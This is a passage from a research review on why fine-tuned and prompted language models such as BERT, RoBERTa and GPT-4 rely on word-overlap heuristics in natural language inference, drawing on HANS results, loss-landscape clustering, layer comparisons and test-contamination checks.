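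They also examined these models at three stages of fine-tuning. Some low-scoring models near the boundary drifted toward the larger cluster, while models near the center of either cluster moved closer to that center. More training would therefore probably not move the central models out of the weaker cluster, and researchers might be able to detect early which heuristic a run will follow.

This might not require a test set like HANS, because convexity gaps measured on MNLI's training data also predict HANS-LO accuracy. But the gaps show only that a model is unusual, and an unusual model can be better than the rest. On CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, large barriers separated just one of 48 models from the others. That model did best on sentences from linguistics papers that weren't used in training. Its answers had a correlation of 0.576 with the correct ones, compared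 with an average of 0.537 for the rest, but with only one such model, the difference may be due to chance.

### Difficulties for the basin account

The clusters also differ on MNLI itself, by half a percentage point, or about 50 of the 9,815 development pairs. The two kinds of minimum are therefore not quite equally good, contrary to the assumption in the original conjecture. The smaller cluster might simply contain runs that learned the task less well.

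Juneja and colleagues reply that cluster membership is more closely tied to HANS-LO than to MNLI. Every model in the smaller cluster is at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean on HANS-LO, compared with at least 1.0 on MNLI. These minimums depend on the smaller cluster's best model. The distance between the two clusters' means is larger on MNLI (2.5 standard deviations) than on HANS-LO (1.9). On the question pairs, the clusters are 7.0 standard deviations apart on the ordinary test and 2.4 on PAWS-QQP.

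The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers measured both the barriers and the ordinary accuracy on the same validation data. The constituent results are better evidence against the idea that the smaller cluster is just worse in general, because if it were, its models shouldn't do better on any set of difficult pairs.

#### Curved paths and rearranged weights

Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths from low-scoring to high-scoring models along which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant, so the two clusters belong to one connected low-loss region. They are separate basins only in the sense that loss rises along the straight line between them. HANS-LO loss peaked along the curved paths, so many models in this region fit MNLI and rely heavily on word overlap. The researchers find it notable that fine-tuning often reaches better models anyway.

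A barrier can also appear between two networks that compute the same function. Reordering the units in a layer and adjusting their connections to match changes the positions of the network's weights but not its output. Averaging the reordered network with the original then mixes unrelated weights. Juneja and colleagues looked for such reorderings within BERT's attention heads and found none. Other equivalent arrangements remain possible, because *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes further symmetries in networks like BERT, and accounting for them can reduce or remove barriers. Whatever causes the barriers, the models do behave differently, since their HANS-LO scores differ.

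In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence against reordering as the usual cause. They copied a network during training, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both on the same data in the same order. With image classifiers, this often produced barriers that a search for matching units couldn't reduce.

Juneja and colleagues found that the Euclidean distance between two models' weights also separates the clusters well. But barrier height is related to distance differently within clusters than between them. This counts against the explanation that all the models lie around one central bump and the height of the barrier between two models depends only on how far apart they are.

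#### RoBERTa and training the classifier first

RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but more pretraining, shows no clear clusters when fine-tuned on MNLI and does better than BERT on HANS-LO. Juneja and colleagues suggest that longer pretraining could explain both. Yet the barriers between RoBERTa models are about as high as those between BERT models, so RoBERTa's runs still end up in different places, though not in two groups.

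Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned copies of BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five tasks, both forms of NLI, the copies with the most pretraining had the highest barriers after a small change to the weights. RoBERTa also differs from BERT in its pretraining task and settings. For both reasons, the length of pretraining may not be what removed the clusters.

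A change to fine-tuning has a similar effect on BERT itself. Juneja and colleagues first trained only the new classifier, with BERT's weights fixed, and then trained everything together. The first stage has only one basin, so all runs should begin the second stage with nearly the same classifier. Training in two stages greatly reduced the convexity gaps and left one mild outlier instead of two clear clusters.

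The result suggests that the classifier's random starting weights help determine which cluster a run joins. But the distribution of HANS-LO scores shifted only slightly. Since most of the spread remained without the clusters, they can't be its main cause, which agrees with the 29% share of the variance calculated above.

### Which layers differ

Convexity gaps compare all of a model's weights at once, so they can't show where in the network two runs differ. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) compared individual layers of the models that scored best and worst on HANS-LO, taking ten of each from the 100 models. This gave 45 pairs within each group and 100 pairs between them.

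Their first method, model stitching, combines the lower layers of one model with the upper layers of another. If $f_{\le l}$ is the first $l$ layers of model $f$ and $g_{>l}$ is the rest of model $g$, the stitched model computes

$$g_{>l}\big(f_{\le l}(x)\big)$$

for an input $x$. Stitching often requires a small trained layer to translate between the two parts, but Brown and colleagues passed the vectors on unchanged. The stitched model can therefore do well only if the upper layers of $g$ can use the vectors from $f$ as they are.

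Stitching two models together in the lower or middle layers barely lowered MNLI accuracy, whichever groups they came from. When more than about three quarters of the layers came from the first model, stitching a high-scoring model to a low-scoring one lowered accuracy considerably, while stitching models from the same group still barely lowered it. In BERT-base, the difference between the groups therefore lies in roughly the last three of the twelve layers.

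The second method, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two layers represent the same examples:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert A_{fg} \rVert^2}{\lVert A_{ff} \rVert\,\lVert A_{gg} \rVert}$$

The matrix $A_{fg}$ contains the covariance of each unit in a layer of $f$ with each unit in a layer of $g$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Higher values mean more similar representations. The two groups diverged in the same late layers, and a distance based on CKA separated them into two clusters. Like the convexity gaps, both methods showed the difference using only MNLI data.

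Brown and colleagues conclude that all the models build generally useful features in their early layers, and that only the late layers differ in whether they use syntax. This would fit the missed connection hypothesis, since even low-scoring models could have the necessary syntactic information but not use it. But stitching on MNLI can't show that the lower layers hold the same syntactic information, because MNLI accuracy hardly depends on that information. The early layers may also match because all runs started from the same weights and fine-tuning changed those layers little. The experiment compared only the extremes, so it doesn't show where the 80 models in between differ.

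#### Heads that detect repeated words

Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, asked whether a single BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI contained separate subnetworks for the heuristic and for syntax that competed during training. They searched for subnetworks by removing attention heads while trying to preserve the full model's predictions, and repeated the search with 12 random seeds.

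With half of the components removed, all 12 subnetworks stayed within about 3 points of the full model on MNLI, but their HANS results varied as much as those of separate fine-tuning runs. Accuracy on clauses under "if" ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. The subnetwork with the highest accuracy on those clauses rejected only 19.5% of the subject-object swaps, while another rejected 41.4%. With 70% of the components removed, the subnetworks still scored 74% to 76% on MNLI but failed almost completely on HANS.

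The subnetworks all shared nine attention heads, so they weren't competing alternatives. Four of the nine connect words that appear in both the premise and the hypothesis, as expected of heads that detect overlap. Removing such heads lowered accuracy on subject-object swaps rather than making the model rely less on overlap. Removing one head in a lower layer reduced that accuracy from 86.7% to 45.4%, and removing three reduced it to 3.6%, while MNLI accuracy fell only from 83.3% to 80.4%.

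Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that BERT first learns to detect shallow features such as repeated words, then comes to rely on more attention heads, which use these features to handle sentence structure. As HANS accuracy rose, more components were needed to match the full model on HANS, but the number needed for MNLI stayed about the same.

This account could explain why HANS-LO scores vary continuously within the larger cluster, since runs may share the overlap detectors but differ in how much they have built on them. The account fits less well with the question-pair models that moved further into the weaker cluster as training continued. The evidence on heads comes mainly from one successful MNLI model, so it doesn't show what happens in runs from the smaller cluster.

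### Why runs split between rules

Random differences seem to matter most at the beginning of training. In one of Kwok and colleagues' image classifiers, changing a single weight at the start produced a barrier, but the same change had much less effect after 0.5% of training. The effect was milder in fine-tuned BERT models, where earlier changes consistently led to higher barriers. These results make it plausible that the first few batches help determine which solution a run reaches, though the experiments measured barriers rather than heuristics.

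The training data affect whether different runs can learn different rules. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, "does", to the front, while a simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, "doesn't". Both rules gave the right answer for every question in the training data, but other training sentences favored one rule or the other.

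All 50 runs in each setting were perfect on ordinary test questions. On questions that separate the rules, the runs whose accuracy had stayed stable during training scored either 0% or 100%. Other runs switched back and forth and ended in between. Mixing sentences that favored different rules produced more of these unstable runs, as did a moderate variety of sentence structures. When the sentences that favored the correct rule had fewer than five structures, models memorized them, and when they had at least 50, models reliably learned the rule.

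BERT's results on MNLI look more like the unstable runs, since no HANS-LO score came near 100%. Zhou and colleagues also found that HANS accuracy fluctuates during fine-tuning while MNLI accuracy changes smoothly, which fits this pattern. MNLI may also be a mixed dataset, with many pairs that the overlap heuristic gets right and a few that it gets wrong. The comparison is loose, because Qin and colleagues trained their models from scratch on artificial sentences with a 72-word vocabulary.

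Their findings partly support McCoy and colleagues' second remedy, more varied training data, but a modest increase in variety could make runs less consistent. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 80 models per setting on the same question task and found that a few still learned the simpler rule even when all the additional sentences favored the correct one.

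Making the models larger didn't remove the split either. Most three-layer models scored around 70%, apparently without applying either rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%, so the larger models were more consistent in applying one rule or the other.

Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights 80 times, then continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, runs of the model with 0.5 billion weights split into two groups. One scored close to 0% because it hadn't learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored at least about 25%, the score expected from guessing. When questions made up more than 20% of the data, all the runs learned the format. The model with 1.5 billion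 weights did so with only 10%. As with BERT's classifier, random weights at the top of a pretrained network were enough to make runs behave differently, although here they differed mainly in whether they had learned an answer format.

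## What more pretraining, larger models and prompting change

Nearly all the experiments on fine-tuning runs used BERT-base, which dates from 2018. Later models have more pretraining, more weights or both, and people often prompt them instead of fine-tuning them. These changes have reduced reliance on the lexical overlap heuristic much more than reliance on the subsequence and constituent heuristics.

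### More pretraining at similar size

RoBERTa has BERT's architecture but was pretrained on about ten times as much text, 160 gigabytes compared with 16. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned both on MNLI with five seeds per model. They also trained BERT-base from random weights, without pretraining. The table gives mean accuracy in percent.

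| Model (2020 results) | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 |

In Tu and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa-base beat BERT-base by 3 points on MNLI and by almost 12 on HANS. Their BERT-base also did better on HANS than McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs, which averaged about 57%, probably because Tu and colleagues allowed up to 20 passes through the training data instead of three.

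They also give scores for each heuristic, pooled across the two labels. A pooled score of $A$ percent implies an accuracy of at least $2A - 100$ percent on the non-entailments, because accuracy on the entailments can't exceed 100%. The last two columns give this lower bound.

| Heuristic | BERT-base, both labels | RoBERTa-base, both labels | BERT-base, non-entailments | RoBERTa-base, non-entailments |
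|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 75.8 | 88.5 | at least 52 | at least 77 |
| Constituent | 59.1 | 70.0 | at least 18 | at least 40 |
| Subsequence | 52.7 | 63.9 | at least 5 | at least 28 |

RoBERTa-base therefore rejected most invalid lexical overlap inferences, but it may still have accepted most of the other invalid ones. RoBERTa-large also erred mainly by accepting invalid inferences. In 2022, *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* reported that it got 99.9% of the HANS entailments right and 56.2% of the non-entailments.

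#### When a preference for syntax appears

BERT already encodes much of syntax, so pretraining on more text may mainly make a model more likely to use it. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested this with classification tasks that could be solved in two ways. In one task, every positive training example had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also had "the" somewhere before "a". A model could learn either rule, so they tested it on sentences where the two rules give different answers. They built 20 such tasks by pairing four linguistic features with five surface features, such as sentence length or capitalization.

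One study pretrained 12 RoBERTa models on between 1 million and 1 billion words and also tested the released RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. Most of these models could learn each linguistic feature when it was the only feature that solved the task. When a surface feature also solved it, the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly relied on the surface feature. Only the released RoBERTa-base showed a consistent preference for the linguistic features, and it still relied on the surface feature much of the time.

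The researchers then replaced a small share of the training examples with ones that contradicted the surface rule. Models pretrained on 1 billion words needed a share somewhere between 0.1% and 0.3% to switch to the linguistic rule. Those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million never fully switched.

These results fit the missed connection hypothesis, because models learned to represent the features long before they preferred them. BERT's 3.3 billion words of pretraining fall in the untested gap between 1 and 30 billion. Only one model was pretrained on 30 billion words, and some of the models pretrained on less text were also smaller, so the amount of text may not be the only cause of the difference. The tasks also concern single sentences, while NLI requires comparing two.

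### Learning from rare exceptions

Even with pretraining, models do well on HANS only if MNLI contains exceptions to the overlap heuristics. Tu and colleagues found 727 non-entailments in the MNLI training set whose hypothesis words all occur in the premise. (McCoy and colleagues had found 261.) They ranked all the non-entailments by overlap and removed increasing numbers of them, starting with those that had the most overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell for every model, and most pretrained models were close to chance after 6.4% of the data was removed. Removing the same number of random pairs made no difference.

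They conclude that pretraining helps a model learn from a few exceptions but doesn't let it handle patterns missing from the training data. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. If the 6.4% refers to the whole training set, it amounts to about 25,000 pairs, most of which had only partial overlap. Removing them also makes overlap a more reliable sign of entailment in the remaining data, which would strengthen the heuristic even in a model that had learned nothing from the exceptions.

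About 85% of the 727 pairs were exceptions to the lexical overlap heuristic that didn't also fit one of the narrower heuristics. This imbalance could explain why models do best on the lexical overlap part of HANS. Tu and colleagues also use it to explain why RoBERTa improved "mainly" on lexical overlap, but their results show similar gains over BERT for all three heuristics (13, 11 and 11 points).

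The explanation fits another of their experiments better. In it, they trained BERT-base on MNLI together with SNLI and two sets of paraphrases. Its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.5% on the lexical overlap pairs, but by less than 3 points on the constituent pairs and less than 1 on the subsequence pairs. RoBERTa-base did not improve overall.

Improvement on HANS also doesn't guarantee improvement on other tests of word order. When the researchers fine-tuned the same models on question pairs and tested them on PAWS-QQP, RoBERTa-base scored 42.6% and BERT-base 36.1%. Sentences in this kind of test average 21 words, compared with 9 in HANS, and have more complex structure. Both models did worse on the longer and more complex sentences.

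### Longer fine-tuning

MNLI's exceptions to the word-overlap heuristic take longer to learn than the rest of the dataset. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, BERT-base's average accuracy on the development set stopped rising after about five passes through the training data, but its accuracy on non-entailments with at least 80% overlap kept rising until about the tenth. This is another reason not to use MNLI accuracy to decide when to stop training.

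Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, measured the effect on the lexical overlap part of HANS. They fine-tuned each model six times, with different seeds and learning rates, and reported median accuracies after one pass and after six. The last column of the table is the sum of the two accuracies minus 100, so guessing scores 0. This is the same measure used in the earlier comparison of BERT with older models.

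| Model (2022 results) | Passes | MNLI | Entailments | Non-entailments (HANS-LO) | Ability to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% | 1 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% | 6 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% | 19 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% | 51 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% | 9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% | 75 |
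| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% | 81 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% | 92 |

RoBERTa-base changed most. It accepted nine in ten invalid inferences after one pass but only a quarter of them after six, while still accepting nearly all the valid ones. Its MNLI accuracy rose by only 1.2 points.

Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the heuristic by the gap between the two accuracies. BERT-base's gap also shrank, from 94 points to 19, but mostly because the model rejected more pairs of both kinds. After six passes, its performance was still close to chance.

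Results from other experiments differ on how much longer training helps BERT-base. Tu and colleagues' 75.8% on the lexical overlap pairs corresponds to 52 in the last column, far above 6. Rajaee and colleagues trained for 20 passes, but accuracy on the whole non-entailment half rose by only 4 points. The benefit for this model seems to depend on other training settings, such as the learning rate. RoBERTa's gain was much larger.

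### Larger models

In *Generalization in NLI*, Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) compared ten models of different sizes, using two versions of the fine-tuning code. The table gives mean accuracy in percent. The MNLI scores are from the first version.

| Model (2021 results) | Weights | MNLI | HANS, standard code | HANS, custom code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4 million | 64.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
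| BERT-mini | 11 million | 72.3 | 51.0 | 52.3 |
| BERT-small | 29 million | 76.5 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| BERT-medium | 42 million | 79.6 | 51.0 | 52.0 |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 83.7 | 54.0 | 69.0 |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 85.9 | 72.0 | 77.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 87.5 | 73.1 | 77.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 90.3 | 80.0 | 82.1 |
| ALBERT-base | 11 million | 83.1 | 66.6 | 69.2 |
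| ALBERT-large | 17 million | 85.1 | 70.6 | 70.5 |

From BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, MNLI accuracy rose by 15 points while HANS accuracy stayed at chance. HANS accuracy began to rise only at BERT-base or BERT-large, depending on the code used. But the number of weights isn't the only factor. ALBERT did far better on HANS than BERT-small despite having fewer weights. It uses the same weights in every layer, so it can be deep with few weights.

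BERT-base's score differed by 15 points between the two versions of the code, although the architecture was the same. The second figure is an average of 16 runs, so chance can't explain the gap. Bhargava and colleagues found that published HANS scores for ordinary BERT-base ranged from 50.0% to 62.5%, below their own 69%. They note that better results on HANS also required longer fine-tuning.

Keeping the pretrained weights fixed during fine-tuning, which might protect what a model learned in pretraining, lowered accuracy on HANS. The researchers did this with adapters, small trainable modules inserted into each layer. RoBERTa-base scored 57.2% with adapters and 73.1% with ordinary fine-tuning, while BERT-large scored 57.2% and 72.0%. These were single runs, but the gaps are large. With all of MNLI available, changing the pretrained weights seems to have helped more than it hurt.

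It is less clear why larger models do better. Bandel and colleagues suspect that pretraining leaves these models better at handling rare patterns. They sorted 3,000 unseen sentences by probability and measured the models' perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The large versions of BERT and RoBERTa had perplexities 4% and 8% lower than the base versions on the probable sentences, and 15% and 33% lower on the improbable ones. The result fits their explanation, but it doesn't show that the same ability helps a model learn from exceptions in MNLI.

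### Prompted models that return to the heuristic

In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) gave RoBERTa-large the same fill-in-the-blank version of NLI that Rajaee and colleagues used with BERT. This format requires no new classifier, so the model can answer before it has seen any labelled pairs.

Without fine-tuning, RoBERTa-large scored 62.6% on HANS and 51.1% on MNLI. Fine-tuning it on 512 pairs per label raised its MNLI accuracy to 84.3% but lowered its HANS accuracy to 54.8%. On the lexical overlap pairs, median accuracy reached 100% for entailments and dropped below 10% for non-entailments. BERT had changed just as rapidly, but RoBERTa-large's HANS accuracy could fall further because it started further above chance.

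Utama and colleagues see this as a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task destroys an ability the network had before. To counter it, they added a penalty for moving weights away from their pretrained values:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss, $\theta_i$ is a weight, $\theta_i^*$ is its value after pretraining, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The share $\alpha$ grows during training, so the penalty matters most at the start. With the penalty, the model scored 60.2% on HANS and 82.7% on MNLI, which recovers most of the accuracy lost on HANS with a small drop on MNLI.

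Training for longer on the same few pairs did not help. Accuracy on the non-entailments dropped immediately and stayed low, whereas Tu and colleagues found that longer training on the full dataset raised it. The number of exceptions to the overlap heuristic may explain the difference. A random sample of 1,536 MNLI pairs contains on average about one non-entailment with full overlap, by McCoy and colleagues' count. A model can train on that one pair many times without learning a general rule from it.

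RoBERTa-large's accuracy on HANS seems to fall and then rise as the training data grows, from 62.6% with no labelled pairs to 54.8% with 1,536 and between 77% and 82% with all 392,702. The figures come from different experiments, but they differ by more than this model's results do between training setups. They also help explain why the penalty succeeded while adapters failed. Protecting pretrained weights is useful when the data contain almost no exceptions, but it may hinder learning when there are enough exceptions to learn from.

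### Worked examples in the prompt

Larger models can learn a task from a few solved examples in the prompt, without changing their weights. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) tested GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, in this way. GPT-3 still did much worse on HANS pairs that contradict the subsequence and constituent heuristics than on pairs that support them. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* interprets the same work as showing that GPT-3 and RoBERTa perform similarly on HANS, and so that having hundreds of times more weights brought little benefit.

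The latter paper then tested ten models in 2023, giving each one eight solved MNLI pairs and asking whether it is "definitely true" that the hypothesis holds. The table gives accuracy in percent for lexical overlap (LO), subsequence (Sub) and constituent (Con). The version name is in brackets where OpenAI offered several versions of GPT-3.5.

| Model (2023 results) | LO, ent. | Sub, ent. | Con, ent. | LO, non-ent. | Sub, non-ent. | Con, non-ent. |
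|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 59 | 55 | 59 | 86 | 76 | 85 |
| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | 81 | 99 | 96 | 99 | 70 | 74 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 84 | 67 | 64 | 98 | 86 | 88 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 96 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 50 | 61 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81 | 69 | 96 | 82 | 27 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 94 | 100 | 98 | 94 | 48 | 49 |
| PaLM | 94 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 57 | 27 |
| Flan-PaLM | 99 | 100 | 100 | 78 | 36 | 3 |
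| Llama 2 | 84 | 98 | 99 | 99 | 78 | 27 |
| CodeLlama | 80 | 95 | 91 | 96 | 56 | 55 |

Each figure comes from only 100 pairs, so a gap between two models means little unless it is at least about 10 to 15 points. The pairs also share templates, which makes the results even less certain.

On lexical overlap, all ten models rejected at least 78% of the invalid inferences, compared with an average of 28% for fine-tuned BERT-base. GPT-4 got 94% right on both labels. The other two heuristics still caused many errors. GPT-4 accepted about half of the invalid inferences for each heuristic, and Flan-PaLM accepted almost every invalid constituent inference.

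Some of the subsequence errors may be ones that people also make. A model that failed on the three garden-path subcases and got everything else in that group right would score about 40%. The paper doesn't break the scores down by subcase, so we can't tell whether the errors follow this pattern. The constituent pairs include no garden-path sentences, so this explanation doesn't apply to errors on them.

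#### Fewer false entailments can mean more rejections

GPT-3 and GPT-4 were about equally good at telling valid constituent inferences from invalid ones. GPT-3 rejected 85% of the invalid inferences and GPT-4 only 49%, but GPT-3 also rejected 41% of the valid ones. Adding each model's accuracy on valid and invalid inferences and subtracting 100 gives 44 for GPT-3 and 47 for GPT-4. On lexical overlap, GPT-4 was much better, scoring 88 on the same measure compared with 45 for GPT-3.

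The same check changes how to interpret a comparison of two versions of GPT-3.5. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. It accepted far more invalid subsequence and constituent inferences than text-davinci-002, which had learned from written demonstrations. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* suggests, mainly because of results on other tasks, that such feedback may harm a model's use of syntax. On these two HANS groups, however, the newer version mainly answered yes more often, and it distinguished valid from invalid inferences about as well as the older one (50 and 57 compared with 53 and 52).

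Flan-PaLM, which is PaLM with additional training on human demonstrations, shows a clearer loss. It rejected fewer invalid inferences than PaLM in all three groups, though both models accepted nearly all the valid ones.

#### Reasoning steps

In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The steps in this experiment were short descriptions of grammar, such as which noun is the subject of each sentence. With these steps, nine of the ten models became worse at telling valid from invalid inferences, and only Flan-PaLM improved. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 56% to 99% on the entailments and fell from 82% to 2% on the non-entailments. GPT-4 changed little, falling from 64% to 58% on the non-entailments.

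GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8% and 9% on the two labels. If it had favored either label, one of these scores would have been higher, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer.

The result is specific to this kind of prompt. The examples showed how to name subjects and verbs, but a model could name them correctly without checking whether the premise guarantees the hypothesis. Newer models trained to reason at length generate their own steps, so this experiment provides little evidence about them.

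#### Shortcuts learned from the prompt itself

The worked examples can also introduce a new shortcut, even in a model that has largely stopped using the lexical overlap heuristic. *DecodingTrust* (2023) used HANS patterns to write a few examples in which one type of sentence always had the same label, although the pattern doesn't determine the label in general. Some of these false cues misled both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but GPT-3.5 was easier to mislead. One cue involving verbs made GPT-4's predictions completely one-sided, while a cue involving relative clauses had little effect.

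### Results from 2025 and 2026

Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on all of HANS. It scored 82%, both without worked examples and with five. They don't report separate scores for the heuristics or labels. GPT-4o scored 91% on MNLI, but their prompt allowed only "yes" or "no", so this score isn't comparable with BERT's 84%, which was on three labels.

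The study mainly tested whether a graph of each sentence's meaning helps. In these graphs, called abstract meaning representations, the nodes stand for events and participants, and the links show who did what. Adding the graphs raised GPT-4o's HANS accuracy to 87% but lowered its MNLI accuracy to 75%. With them, the model also rejected 1,759 more HANS pairs. The researchers conclude that the graphs exaggerate small differences between sentences and make the model more likely to answer "non-entailment", which happens to help on HANS.

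Even without the graphs, these numbers give a minimum for GPT-4o's errors. A gain of 5 points is about 1,500 pairs, so nearly all the additional rejections must have been correct. Even allowing for rounding, GPT-4o had previously wrongly accepted at least 1,400 or so of the 15,000 non-entailments, or about 10%.

Min, Yang and Wein also fine-tuned BERT-base on the graphs alone. The paper's main text and one table report that these models labelled about 98% of HANS pairs as entailment, but an appendix gives the same figure for non-entailment. The appendix is almost certainly wrong, because the sentence containing the figure attributes it to a preference for entailment.

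Models much larger than RoBERTa still do poorly when fine-tuned on only a few examples. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from the OPT and OLMo2 families on 128 examples from either MNLI or SNLI. They merged the labels into two, so random guessing scores 50% on both tests.

| Model (2025 results) | HANS after MNLI | HANS after SNLI |
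|---|---|---|
| OPT, 2.7 billion weights | 51.7% | 51.4% |
| OPT, 30 billion | 59.3% | 58.8% |
| OLMo2, 7 billion | 52.7% | 61.8% |
| OLMo2, 13 billion | 51.3% | 57.3% |
| OLMo2, 32 billion | 61.5% | 66.7% |

The largest OLMo2 model has about 90 times as many weights as RoBERTa-large but scored 10 to 20 points lower than RoBERTa-large did after training on all of MNLI. The lower score fits the earlier evidence that a model needs some exceptions to learn from, since a sample of 128 pairs will usually contain no exception with full overlap. The different training methods may also contribute to the gap.

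Boglioni and colleagues mainly asked whether models that improve on one unusual test set also improve on others. They found no consistent pattern after controlling for ordinary accuracy. Scores on the same two tests could rise together in one model and move in opposite directions in another. A better HANS score is therefore weak evidence that a model is better at NLI in general.

#### Overlap in the vectors of newer models

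Some newer models turn a sentence into a vector so that other programs can search for texts with similar meanings. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested whether such vectors reflect meaning or shared words. Each item has a sentence $a$, a paraphrase $p$ and a distractor $x$ that shares many words with $a$ but means something else. A model succeeds if the two sentences with the same meaning are closest:

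$$d(a,p) < \min\{d(a,x),\, d(p,x)\}$$

where $d$ is the distance between two vectors. The researchers took vectors from every layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and of two models trained specifically to produce sentence vectors. Shared words caused errors at all depths, though fewer in the later layers. The two specialized models were almost perfect when the distractor named a different person or thing. They did much worse when it changed only an attribute, such as a color, or a relation, such as who is the subject and who is the object.

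The last case closely resembles the subject-object swap in HANS, but the test doesn't measure NLI. It compares vectors computed separately for each sentence, while a model that answers a question about two sentences can process them together. When Bhargava and colleagues had BERT-large encode the premise and hypothesis separately, it scored between 51% and 53% on HANS, compared with 72% to 78% when it encoded them together. The 2026 results are therefore a reason to be cautious about search and similarity scores, but only indirect evidence about entailment judgments.

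### Old failures and current models

In 2022, Bandel and colleagues recommended that researchers use large, sufficiently trained models as the baseline when developing remedies for overlap heuristics or assessing progress, citing Samuel Bowman, one of MNLI's creators, on the latter. The lexical overlap results show why the baseline matters. In 2019, BERT accepted every subject-object swap in HANS. By 2022, RoBERTa-large rejected 92% of the invalid lexical overlap inferences, which include those swaps. Anyone still citing the BERT result as a limit of language models would have been wrong about models already in use.

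The older results still hold for the models they describe. Min, Yang and Wein fine-tuned BERT-base again in 2025 with newer software, and their ten runs averaged 52% on HANS and labelled 94.7% of the pairs as entailment. A small model fine-tuned on MNLI today should perform similarly, and a larger model fine-tuned on very few examples may do little better.

GPT-4o, a widely used model, still made some errors on HANS in 2025, but it is no longer among the leading models, so its score is not evidence that the strongest models of late 2026 fail on the same pairs. A useful test of those models would report results separately for each subcase and label.

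### Whether models have seen the test

HANS, its labels and the code that generates it have been public since 2019. Many papers also quote its sentences and explain the correct answers. A language model's web training data may include this material, so a high score could partly reflect memorization.

Memorization of HANS answers is unlikely to explain RoBERTa's gain. RoBERTa came out only a few months after HANS, and its pretraining text was Wikipedia, books, news, stories and web pages. Its accuracy on HANS also fell sharply when Tu and colleagues removed the high-overlap exceptions from MNLI, which shouldn't happen if it had memorized the answers.

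The evidence for later models is thin. Boglioni and colleagues tested OPT and OLMo2 with two methods for detecting memorized test data, and most results were inconclusive. They think the models are unlikely to have simply memorized the test sets, and scores of 51% to 67% on HANS support this. OLMo2's training data are public, but searching such a large collection proved harder than they expected.

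The developers of the GPT models have not published their training data. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* mentions that Google's chatbot Bard, which was not part of the experiments, said it had seen test sets like HANS. The GPT models did not say this when the researchers asked them about the study's other test data. Both answers are weak evidence because a chatbot can be wrong about its own training.

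Contamination could inflate GPT-4's 94% on the lexical overlap pairs, but it can hardly explain why the same model got only half of the invalid constituent inferences right. If a model had merely learned that HANS-like sentences often involve invalid inferences, it would reject too many valid ones, which would lower its accuracy on the entailment half.

Researchers could partly check for memorization by using the HANS generator code to produce new pairs from the same templates with different nouns and verbs. A model that had memorized individual pairs would do worse on the new ones, but one that had learned the templates would still pass. Detecting template learning would require constructions that HANS doesn't contain, in which every word of the hypothesis still appears in the premise.
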